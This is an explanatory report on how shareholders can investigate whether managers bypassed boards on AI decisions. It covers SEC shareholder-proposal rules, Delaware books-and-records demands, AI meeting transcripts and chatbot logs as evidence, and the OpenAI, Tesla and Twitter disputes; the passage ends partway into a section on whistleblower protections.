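Large shareholders can often meet executives or directors privately, but SEC rules generally stop a company from giving selected investors important information that it withholds from the public. Questions about dates and procedure are therefore more likely to get an answer than questions about test results. An investor in the bank could ask when the risk committee first discussed the lending model, whether the committee had to approve the launch, and who decides which models the committee sees. The committee's chair is the best person to ask. If the investor relations department replies instead, the investor should ask for the answer in writing. Small shareholders can ask the same questions at the annual meeting, though the company may choose which ones to take.

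A refusal to answer proves little, since lawyers often advise companies to stay vague. An answer that conflicts with a filing is more useful. Henderson and Smith report that some investors now use AI to compare filings with sources such as job postings and employee reviews. One such investor told EY that companies can no longer hide things in the footnotes.

Large investors have become more careful about pressuring companies. In 2025 SEC staff issued guidance that investors who engage with a company may face additional reporting requirements. Henderson and Smith found that some investors have responded by letting companies set the agenda. A company that bypassed its board is unlikely to bring that up.

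Proxy advisers can put pressure on boards by recommending votes against directors. Under an AI policy introduced for 2025, Glass Lewis generally does not oppose directors merely because a company discloses little about AI. It may recommend votes against the responsible directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders and it finds the board's oversight, response or disclosure inadequate. ISS's general policy allows it to oppose directors over serious failures of risk oversight, which could include AI. Both policies are therefore likely to be used after a disaster, when an investigator will already know something went wrong.

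In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of American investors thought every company should clearly disclose its board's oversight of AI, and 49% thought a committee charter or similar document should set out that responsibility. But investors rarely vote directors out. S&P 500 directors averaged 96% support in 2026, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees averaged 97%, according to Henderson and Smith. The influence of proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis may shrink. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a review of the rules that govern them, and Glass Lewis has said it will stop issuing its standard voting recommendations in 2027.

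### Shareholder proposals and the plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held as little as $2,000 of stock for long enough can have a company print her proposal in its proxy statement and put it to a vote. Most proposals are only advisory, so the board can ignore the result. The company's response can be more useful to an investigator than the vote. A board that opposes a proposal on AI oversight normally prints its reasons, often with a description of the oversight it claims to provide. The investigator can compare that dated statement, made on the board's behalf, with what happened.

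Nine of the 29 technology proposals that Wenger counted in 2025 explicitly concerned companies' use of AI, compared with nine of 36 in 2024. Several were at Meta, including requests for reports on the use of data in AI and on deepfakes in child exploitation. None of the Meta proposals passed, though Wenger notes that several had high support among shareholders unaffiliated with the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls about 61% of its votes. If he opposed a proposal that received 16% of all votes, about 41% of the votes he doesn't control would have been in favor.

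*2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) reports that AI proposals in 2026 generally dealt with board oversight, unethical use of data, false information, and effects on workers and the environment. It classifies AI as a social issue, and no social proposal passed at any Russell 3000 company in the first half of the year. Environmental and social proposals at S&P 500 companies averaged 15% support, compared with 33% for governance proposals. Some AI proposals did better in 2024, when requests for reports on AI won about 43% of the vote at Netflix and 37% at Apple, but a proposal for an AI committee on Amazon's board won only about 10%. Investors may be more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organize itself.

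Shareholders may soon lose the ability to question companies through shareholder proposals. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal out of their proxy statement used to be able to ask SEC staff whether they objected. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and ended the practice on August 14, 2026. Disputes have started moving to the courts, and Patterson and colleagues report that a federal court ordered at least one company to include a proposal it had tried to exclude. They cite estimates that shareholders submitted as many as 40% to 50% fewer proposals in 2026 than in 2025.

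On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (SEC, 2026) argues that Congress never gave the agency the authority to decide which proposals companies must print, and that the rule has held back the development of state law. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, says the change is not an attempt to silence shareholders. States could write their own rules and compete to attract companies, and shareholders could still send out their own proxy materials.

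Opponents reply that few shareholders could afford to do that. No state currently requires a company to publish shareholders' proposals in its own documents, as the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* points out. Company bylaws could provide for proposals, but boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. A related SEC proposal would end the public notices that some investors file when they urge others to vote a certain way. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, worries about losing both kinds of document as sources.

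The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day* (2026), shareholder advocate James McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would explain. That is a large benefit for the cost, but it comes from proposals that passed, so it is weak evidence about AI proposals, which usually fail. A better argument for keeping the rule in AI cases is that a proposal can make a board address a subject it would have preferred to leave out. Companies tend to avoid drawing attention to bad news, as *Defending the Disclosure Ecosystem* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) contends.

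None of this answers the SEC's legal argument. If the SEC lacks the authority, the rule's benefits are a reason for Congress to pass a law, and McRitchie notes that even some supporters of rescission want one. Comments closed on November 20, and as of December 1 the SEC could still hold a final vote in time for the 2027 annual meeting season. The rule remained in force until then.

The same proposal, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), lists Item 407 among the rules it would amend. Item 407 contains the requirement to describe the board's role in risk oversight. Another part of the item, on how shareholders communicate with the board, refers to Rule 14a-8, so the amendment would probably only remove that reference. A separate proposal from November, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list Item 407.

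A wider review of the SEC's disclosure rules could do more. In January 2026 Atkins ordered SEC staff to reconsider all of Regulation S-K, which he thinks gives investors too much immaterial detail (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). He has also criticized disclosure rules that pressure companies to adopt particular governance practices, which JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) describes as a complaint about "regulation by shaming". Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* (2026) expected a proposal that might cover risk factors and corporate governance. The SEC had apparently not published the proposal by early December, and Item 407(h) still applied.

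## Obtaining board minutes and other internal records

Contradictions in a company's public statements can help an investigator obtain its internal records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect board minutes and some other documents by making a books-and-records demand, without first suing over the decision she is investigating. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Judging by the first rulings since then, a shareholder can still get the records that would show a board never approved an AI system, but it will be much harder to get those that would show management misled the directors.

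### Who can make a demand, and on what evidence

Any shareholder of a Delaware corporation, even one with a single share, can demand to inspect its records. Employees, customers and journalists can't unless they own stock. The demand has to be in writing and under oath. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

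A shareholder who sues for board records must still own her shares when she files. Sidley Austin's *Timing Is Everything* (2026) describes a shareholder who demanded records before a merger closed but didn't sue until after the merger had canceled the shares. The court dismissed the case in April 2026. A shareholder investigating an AI decision at a company about to be bought therefore has to move quickly enough to sue before the deal closes.

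The demand also needs a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. A shareholder can demand records to investigate possible wrongdoing by directors or officers, but not just out of curiosity about how a lending model works.

A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. She needs some evidence from which a judge could infer that wrongdoing may have occurred, but she doesn't have to show that it probably did or that she could win a lawsuit over it.

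The Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026) shows how little evidence can be enough to justify an investigation. Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed in August 2025 to a $12.3 billion takeover by the investment firm Thoma Bravo. Its proxy statement told shareholders that no executive officer had discussed a future job with the buyer before the company signed. But the day after the announcement, the chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!", and news articles quoted him saying "I'm going nowhere." Thoma Bravo's messages showed that it wanted to keep the existing managers. The proxy statement also described board discussions that did not appear in the minutes. A magistrate, a judicial officer whose rulings a judge can review, held in August 2026 that these inconsistencies justified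 an investigation.

The hypothetical bank told investors in February that it might one day use AI to decide loans, a month after its vendor announced the system's launch. That conflict would probably give a shareholder a credible basis for demanding records, but a proxy statement that simply doesn't mention AI would not.

Shareholders may also be able to rely on evidence that emerges after their demand. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this in a 3–2 decision, as Rosenello and Brown (2026) report in *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*. The case also concerned information from confidential sources. Barnard, in *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions*, thinks the ruling will matter most in high-profile matters where facts are still coming out. AI decisions often fit that description, since a newspaper may publish a leaked test report months after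 its first article.

### The records a shareholder can ask for

The amended law, in force since March 25, 2025, defines "books and records" by a list, most of which appears in Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*. The most useful items for an AI investigation are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any action the board or a committee took, and materials the directors received "in connection with actions taken". The list also covers annual financial statements, recent communications to shareholders generally, and the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence. It does not include emails or text messages. It covers management's own test reports and vendor contracts only if the directors received them for a decision.

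The words "in connection with actions taken" could matter a great deal for AI. If the bank's risk committee voted to approve the lending model, the paper it received is on the list. If management presented the model "for information" and the directors took no action, the bank could argue that the slides are not on the list. A shareholder would still get the minutes, but they might record only that the committee "received an update on technology".

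The stockholder must also describe the records with reasonable particularity and show that they are specifically related to her purpose. In the December 2025 decision *Moran v. Unation*, the Court of Chancery read this to mean that the records must be "essential and sufficient" for the purpose, according to JD Supra's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision*.

*Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*, which arose from a private company's acquisition, shows how little a broad demand can yield. Sidley Austin's *Amended Section 220 Takes Shape* (2026) explains that a magistrate accepted both of the shareholder's purposes but ordered little more than a current table of the company's owners and a narrow set of board materials. The company had already volunteered its financial statements. Most of the other records would have helped the shareholder's analysis, but the shareholder had not shown that they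 were necessary and essential to it.

A demand for "all documents about artificial intelligence" would therefore probably fail. A shareholder in the bank would do better to ask for:

- the risk committee's minutes and written consents from six months before the January launch to the date of the demand
- any policy on models that the board or a committee approved, with the papers it received at the time
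- any paper on the lending model that directors received before voting on it
- if the committee met without keeping minutes, whatever emails or notes record what it decided

A shareholder who gets these records may not be able to publish them. The law lets a company impose reasonable limits on how shareholders use and distribute what they inspect, and black out passages unrelated to the purpose of the inspection. The public often learns what the records contain only when someone quotes them in a lawsuit.

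The court can order records beyond the list in two situations. The first is when the company lacks board minutes or certain other formal records. The court can then order what Mondaq's *Dexit Strategy* calls their "functional equivalent", such as an email in which the risk committee's chair summarizes what the committee decided. These substitutes must still be necessary and essential to the shareholder's purpose.

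To get any other record, she must show a "compelling need" for it and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary and essential. That standard of proof is higher than the one in most civil cases, where a party only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

### Silent minutes and missing minutes

These rules have an odd consequence for AI decisions. Suppose three banks launched the same lending model in January, and each bank's own rules required its risk committee to approve the model first. All three committees met in December. Ashford Bank's minutes don't mention the model but are otherwise complete. Birch Bank kept no minutes of its meeting. Calder Bank's minutes record that the committee went into executive session, a part of the meeting for directors alone, but not what it discussed there.

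Birch Bank kept no minutes, so a shareholder can ask for substitutes, such as the directors' notes and emails. Ashford Bank did keep minutes, so it can argue that nothing is missing and that a shareholder must show a compelling need for anything more. A shareholder therefore has a better chance of seeing the directors' emails at Birch.

Calder Bank's position is close to Dayforce's. According to Dayforce's proxy statement, the directors had discussed Thoma Bravo's approach, rival bidders and the price in executive sessions at three meetings. The minutes recorded only that the sessions took place, and Dayforce acknowledged that some had no separate minutes. The shareholders argued that emails and notes were the functional equivalent of the missing minutes. The magistrate instead applied the stricter test and refused their request, because the proxy statement's extra detail did not prove that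 they needed the emails and the lack of separate minutes did not prove that any other records existed.

This is difficult for shareholders, who must prove that documents they have never seen exist and are important. Renck (2026) notes in *Another "Minute About Minutes"* that older decisions might have allowed the inspection. Before the amendments, a serious mismatch between the minutes and the proxy statement often gave shareholders access to informal records.

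The magistrate did order Dayforce to hand over the business plans and financial forecasts that its proxy statement had identified and its board had reviewed at four meetings. A shareholder investigating AI should therefore look for the names and dates of documents. A request for "emails about the lending model" is likely to fail, but one for "the independent test report of November 20, which the risk committee received in December" would have a much better chance. She might find these details in the minutes or in a vendor's publicity.

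Inaccurate minutes may help her more than incomplete ones. According to InvestmentNews' *Chicago pension funds win Delaware order over Paramount-Skydance merger files*, another magistrate ordered Paramount Global on June 5, 2026 to produce informal board materials about three directors who left a special committee during merger negotiations. The magistrate had found that the formal minutes described their departures inaccurately. If the older law governed that case, the order is a weaker guide to future demands.

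Courts could still soften the *Dayforce* approach. Both *Dayforce* and *Mendoza* are magistrates' rulings, and neither concerned AI. The early cases have mostly been about mergers or the value of shares. For example, the first ruling discussed in Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) concerned a shareholder who wanted to value his stake. A judge might see a more compelling need when a company's product has injured people.

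The lack of any recorded approval of the model in Ashford Bank's minutes is also useful evidence. The list includes records of the committee's votes and written consents, so if the shareholder receives a complete set and finds no approval, she has most of what she needs to show that management bypassed the committee. The bank could answer that the minutes left out a vote that took place, but it would then have to produce other records to prove it, which would undermine its claim that the formal record was enough.

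How badly the amendments hurt an investigation therefore depends on the kind of bypass she suspects:

| What she suspects | Records that would show it | Likely access under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Management never got a required approval | Minutes and written consents | Good |
| Management never made a required report | Minutes, and the papers for each meeting | Good for minutes; papers may be out of reach if the board took no action |
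| The report came too late | Minutes, the vendor contract, the launch record | Good for minutes; poor for the rest |
| The report was misleading | The board's paper, and management's own test results and emails | Good for the paper if directors voted on it; poor for the rest |
| An oversight gap: no rule covered the decision | Committee charters, board-approved policies, minutes | Good |

To detect a misleading report, a shareholder has to compare what the directors read with what management knew, but the amended law lets her obtain at most what the directors read.

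### Whether Delaware narrowed the right too far

The case for the amendments is mainly that demands had become slow and expensive to resolve. Disputes over them often took months, especially when shareholders wanted emails and texts, and took up a growing share of the court's time, according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* describes some court-ordered inspections as almost as extensive as the document searches in a full lawsuit. The company, and therefore all its other shareholders, must pay for that search before anyone has shown that a director did anything wrong. A low burden of proof makes sense for access to a few sets of minutes, but it is harder to defend for access to every director's email, because a shareholder could then make a demand mainly to look for something to sue over.

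Opponents of the current law can point to the 2021 Boeing case, in which shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents from the company before filing their complaint. Their claim that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety relied heavily on what was missing from its minutes and agendas, so it might well have survived under today's law. But some of the best evidence that directors knew they were falling short was informal, including Arthur Collins's email proposing a meeting devoted to quality. A shareholder today would need to show a compelling need for that email without knowing it existed.

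The loss matters because a derivative suit needs specific facts from the start. If a shareholder can't get them through a demand, the suit may fail before anyone looks for them. In February 2025, while Delaware's overhaul bill was still pending, Roy Shapira called attention to "an overlooked cost" of the overhaul on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Both camps can overstate how much the amendments changed. Access to informal records was the exception even under the old law, as Morris James (2026) notes in an account of a case against The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. A shareholder wanted to investigate the company's move from Delaware to Nevada, and the court limited the inspection to formal board documents. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2026. This weakens both the complaint that the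 amendments took away a routine right to emails and the argument for passing them, since judges were already refusing excessive demands.

The Harvard forum's article predicts that companies with thorough and consistent board records will gain the most protection. A company that wants to keep its emails private now has a strong reason to keep minutes, which is good, but *Dayforce* suggests that the minutes don't have to be informative. Under a better rule, a shareholder who showed that the minutes conflict with the company's public account could see a few people's messages from around the date of the decision. That would cost far less than the Boeing search and would still cover most misleading reports.

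### How a court reconstructs a meeting

Minutes, agendas and slides can settle what happened at a meeting when the people who attended disagree. In *NCP US Terminals LP v. Odfjell Terminals US Holdings, LLC* (2026), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a dispute between the two owners of a company with storage terminals in Houston and Charleston. One issue was whether the board had discussed a $350 million refinancing at a meeting in November 2023. The chief executive and a board member for one owner testified that it had, but Adrian Lenning, a board member for the other owner, testified that it had not.

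McCormick found it more likely than not that the discussion took place. One slide in the refinancing section of management's presentation gave the $350 million figure. The minutes recorded that a board member asked for a forecast of the company's cash "including the impact of refinancing", and Lenning conceded that management could not have prepared one without knowing the numbers. McCormick thought it unlikely that the board skipped a whole section of the presentation, since the meeting lasted two days and was not rushed.

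She did not find that the board had approved the refinancing at that meeting. The agenda listed the 2024 budget for approval but the refinancing as an update. In December the board members received a written consent that allowed management to seek terms for the loan. Five of the six signed it electronically, and the sixth, who had trouble with the software, signed at the next meeting, in February 2024. Even then, management and the board understood that the company could not sign a credit agreement without another vote.

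The same distinctions apply to an AI system. Suppose the bank's December board pack includes a slide headed "AI lending: national launch in first quarter", under an agenda item marked "for information". If the meeting was long and the minutes record a question about the loan officers, the directors probably discussed the launch. That would make it hard for them to claim later that they knew nothing about it, but it would not show that they approved it. If they voted, the investigator should check whether they allowed management to negotiate with a vendor, run a pilot or launch the model nationally.

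McCormick heard six witnesses over four days and had 351 exhibits, advantages that a shareholder making a books-and-records demand does not have. The company was a limited liability company whose owners had written their own governing agreement, but her way of weighing the evidence would work equally well for a corporation. Access is the bigger difficulty, because in a corporation a slide that directors received only for information might not be on the amended list, although it could be the best evidence of what they knew. A shareholder should argue that the list covers the whole board pack if the directors took any related action at the meeting.

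### AI transcripts and chatbot logs

Meeting transcription software is producing a new kind of evidence. On August 28, 2026, the Court of Chancery issued a post-trial opinion in a case with both official minutes and AI-generated transcripts of the same board meetings. Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) describes the transcripts as in effect an alternate record. The court cited the transcripts in assessing the board's motives, though the outcome did not depend on them, as Sidley Austin explains in a later summary.

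Minutes tend to leave out motive. For example, a bank's minutes might record that the committee approved a lending model to improve service, while a transcript might show that the directors spent twenty minutes discussing savings on salaries and one minute on wrongful rejections. A transcript could also help the directors by preserving a hard question they asked that the minutes left out.

A transcript can also mislead. The software can mishear a name or attribute a remark to the wrong person, and a sarcastic comment looks sincere in print. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* warns that a single meeting may now leave a recording, a transcript, an AI summary and formal minutes, all of which may differ. When they conflict, an investigator should check the recording, if one exists, because the software produced the transcript and the summary from it.

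Transcripts could also change what shareholders can get under Section 220. If a committee kept no minutes, a transcript would be an obvious functional equivalent. If it kept minutes that omit the AI decision, the shareholder would still need to show a compelling need, but she could at least name a specific record. The shareholders in *Dayforce* could not prove that informal records of the executive sessions existed, and evidence that transcription software was running would have helped them do so.

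Many companies will respond by deleting transcripts. Skadden (2026) considers routine deletion defensible in normal circumstances, but once a company expects litigation, it must preserve relevant AI transcripts and summaries like any other record. A shareholder should therefore write to the company early and ask it to preserve recordings, transcripts and chatbot logs, even before she knows what to demand. Disappearing messages create a similar problem. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) discusses litigation over the World Wrestling Entertainment merger, where the court considered the loss of evidence after key participants used the messaging app Signal and changed how long it kept their messages.

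Chatbot logs may be even more revealing, because people ask chatbots things they would not put in an email. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio met certain targets. When that payment looked likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid it. Krafton then dismissed three of the studio's leaders. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed, *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*.

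In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled that the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. She found that Krafton had "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations", as eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) reports. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for meeting the targets, leaving damages for later. Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant logs.

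Similar logs could settle whether a manager honestly thought a project was too small for the board, which is one of the hardest questions about a bypass. If the bank's head of lending asked a chatbot how to describe the model so that it would not need the risk committee's approval, that question would be much stronger evidence of intent than anything in the minutes. He probably couldn't keep it secret by calling it legal advice. Skadden notes that a federal court in New York refused to treat an executive's exchanges with a public AI platform as confidential communications with a lawyer. A federal court in Michigan did protect some AI-assisted drafts, but they belonged to a man who was representing himself.

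A books-and-records demand would rarely reach an executive's chatbot logs. The logs in *Krafton* came out in a contract dispute, where the parties could search each other's files. It is often easier for a shareholder to check whether an employee, vendor or business partner has already sued over the same AI system. Exhibits from that case may be public and may identify a document precisely enough to support a demand.

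### Inspection rights in Texas, Britain and Germany

A shareholder's inspection rights generally depend on where the company is incorporated, not where it has its headquarters. The Court of Chancery held in 2020 that Delaware law governs inspections at a Delaware corporation based in California, even though California has its own inspection statute.

Texas matters for AI because Tesla and SpaceX are incorporated there. A shareholder can inspect a Texas company's minutes and other records for a proper purpose if she has owned shares for at least six months or holds at least 5% of them. A 2025 law excludes emails, text messages and similar communications unless they carry out an action by the company. It also lets a listed company refuse a demand connected to a derivative suit that the same shareholder is pursuing. This makes a demand much less useful for the most common purpose of shareholder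 demands in Delaware.

British shareholders have no general right to see board minutes. A company must keep minutes of its directors' meetings for ten years, but shareholders can inspect only the minutes of shareholder meetings. To get board papers, an investor usually has to sue and ask the court to order disclosure. An investor who sues on the company's behalf needs the court's permission to continue. Although the published schedule of matters reserved for the board is easier to get in Britain than in America, the minutes that would show whether the board followed it are harder to get.

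German shareholders can't inspect the minutes of the management or supervisory board, but they can question management at the annual meeting and seek a special audit. The management board must answer any question if the shareholder needs the information to judge an agenda item, unless the answer would seriously harm the company. Shareholders can also vote to appoint a special auditor to examine a particular decision. If the vote fails, investors with 1% of the share capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court to appoint one. They need facts that suggest dishonesty or a serious breach of the law or the company's articles. The special auditor can question managers and search the company's files, including test results that the directors never saw, and any shareholder can obtain the report.

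## Whistleblowers, former directors and incidents

A shareholder who inspects a company's records will rarely see the emails and test results that would show that management misled the board. These usually come out when an employee or director speaks up, a regulator demands them, or a system fails badly enough that people ask who approved it.

### What each source can know

Suppose a bank's rules require independent testers to examine a lending model, and the risk committee to approve it, before launch. An engineer on the project can see that the testers never received the model, but probably can't see whether the committee knew this and approved the launch anyway. A director on the committee knows what management told the committee, but not what management left out. If the engineer can date the launch and the director remembers a paper describing the model as "independently tested", their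 accounts together are strong evidence of a misleading report, though neither would be enough alone.

A sitting director of a Delaware company can inspect its records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, which is a much broader right than a shareholder's. The right ends when the director leaves the board, so former directors rely largely on memory.

A regulator can compel both accounts. The SEC, for example, can demand emails and question witnesses under oath. But regulators look for breaches of the laws they enforce, and they often close an investigation without publishing anything. The 2026 judgment against two former executives of Star Entertainment, the Australian casino company, is unusually informative because the regulator took the case to court.

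Of the three sources, an incident is the weakest evidence about the board, because a model can fail even after directors examined it carefully and may work well for years even if management hid it from them.

Insiders who speak publicly have often lost their jobs or fallen out with the chief executive, so an investigator should check their accounts rather than dismiss them. The investigator should ask whether the insider saw the event or only heard about it, and whether a dated document could confirm it.

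### ChatGPT's release and a test in India

Helen Toner was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Six months later she explained why on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

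In October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots and documents to support this. Toner said the executives later tried to play down what they had told the board. She also said Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, but after years of this the four directors could no longer believe him.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal. The firm concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. Taylor added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. None of this addresses whether the board knew about ChatGPT beforehand. WilmerHale's full report might, but OpenAI did not release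 it to employees, the press or the public, according to Transformer.

Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, answered more directly in *The Economist*, writing that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable argument that nobody at the time thought the launch was a major AI decision. The launch also shows why a company shouldn't judge a release only by how new the model is, since ChatGPT put an existing model in front of far more people.

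Toner did not say that any rule required Altman to tell the board before the launch. If there was no such rule and he did not mislead the directors, the launch looks more like an oversight gap than a bypass. Her claim about safety processes is more serious, because directors who receive false information about safeguards can't judge whether a release is safe.

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was not a committee of either company's directors, to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that the safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged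 that small tests had used an early version of GPT-4 without the safety board's prior review.

Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, and a company spokesman contradicted it, but its central claim held up. An investigator should therefore check a denial as well as the accusation.

In 2025 Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it at the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

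If Hagey's account is right, the claim about the three approvals is the clearest evidence of a bypass in these episodes, because it was a specific false statement to directors about a safety review. The missed review in India broke a rule about the safety board. Whether it also bypassed OpenAI's directors depends on whether management had to report it to them, which the public accounts don't establish.

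OpenAI is an imperfect guide to listed companies. Its directors served a nonprofit meant to put the public good ahead of profit, so they had reason to object to a launch that shareholders would have welcomed. It had no public shareholders who could demand its minutes, and it published no proxy statement to compare with Toner's account. The committee that can now halt its releases did not yet exist. But its directors depended on the chief executive for information, much as a listed company's directors do.

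### The chips ordered for Tesla

The best-known dispute of this kind at a listed company concerns AI chips. According to an internal Nvidia memo from December 2023, Elon Musk was redirecting 12,000 H100 processors from Tesla, where he is chief executive, to X, the social network he owned privately. In exchange, Tesla would receive chips that X had ordered for January and June. *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (Malik, 2024) relays CNBC's finding that the swap delayed more than $500 million worth of processors for Tesla by months.

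Musk replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024), in a letter to Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, argued that this contradicted his promise in April 2024 to raise Tesla's stock of the chips from 35,000 to 85,000 by the end of the year. The two statements are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because the promised increase was 50,000 chips and, according to Data Center Dynamics, Musk said in June that an almost finished extension of Tesla's Texas factory would house 50,000. Nvidia's emails are more awkward for him, because employees wrote in them that his comments to investors about Tesla's spending on chips conflicted with Tesla's bookings.

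The emails are good evidence of where the chips went, because they come from a supplier with no obvious reason to invent the change. But they don't show whether Tesla's directors knew about it. According to Warren, Denholm said of the reports, "it's not true", after Musk had acknowledged the swap. Denholm may have been disputing only the suggestion of wrongdoing. If she was denying the swap itself, that would suggest nobody had properly informed her.

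Nasdaq, where Tesla trades, requires a company's audit committee or another independent group of directors to review the company's transactions with insiders for conflicts of interest. An investigator should ask whether the swap counted as an insider transaction and, if so, whether that review took place. Tesla could support Musk's explanation with construction schedules from December 2023 showing when it could have installed the chips.

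Shareholders sued in June 2024. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarizes their claims that Musk breached his duties by founding xAI, hiring Tesla employees to work there, diverting chips to X and xAI, and using Tesla's data. They also accuse the other directors of failing to oversee him. The complaint does not quite accuse Musk of bypassing the board, since it describes him as acting "with the evident approval of his board", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). If the directors knew and let him proceed, they failed to protect Tesla from a conflict of interest, but he did not hide the decision from them.

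Musk and the other directors call the wider set of claims "a laundry list of disagreements", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). They argue that Tesla had no legitimate interest in developing an AI chatbot, and that the remaining claims second-guess "routine business judgments that yielded no unfair profit". At a hearing covered in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction* (2025), the directors' lawyer warned the court against becoming "a corporate nanny". That is a fair objection to judges managing a chief executive's time, but it is weaker for the chips, because Musk had a personal interest on the other side of the exchange.

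No court has decided who is right. Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas on the day the suit over the chips was filed, and they adopted a bylaw requiring such suits to go to Texas courts. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery enforced the bylaw and dismissed the case without considering the allegations. The shareholders who sued appealed in May, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026) reported, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

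The choice of court may determine whether Tesla's internal records become public. Texas lets companies restrict derivative suits, and in 2025 Tesla adopted a bylaw that requires shareholders to hold at least 3% of its stock, a stake worth billions of dollars, to bring one.

### A security chief's account of Twitter's board

A dispute at Twitter is a closer example of the misleading reporting that someone investigating AI oversight might look for, although it concerned cybersecurity. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, complained to the SEC and other federal agencies in July 2022, when the company was still publicly traded. He alleged that the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, had told him to give the board an oral report on security instead of a detailed written one, and that management had given the board's risk committee misleading figures in December 2021. By his account, the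 committee was told that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but not that the software had found about a third of the machines insecure.

Twitter said that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. No court ruled on whether management had misled the committee.

Zatko's complaint was unusually useful because he knew both the underlying data and what management gave the directors, and few engineers know both. His most important claim was also easy to check, since an investigator with access to the records could compare the committee's slides with the software's output from that month. The same comparison would work for an AI model's error rates.

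### Which reports the law protects

An employee who finds that management bypassed the board risks being fired for reporting it. American law protects her only if her report fits certain categories, most of which cover only suspected violations of the law.

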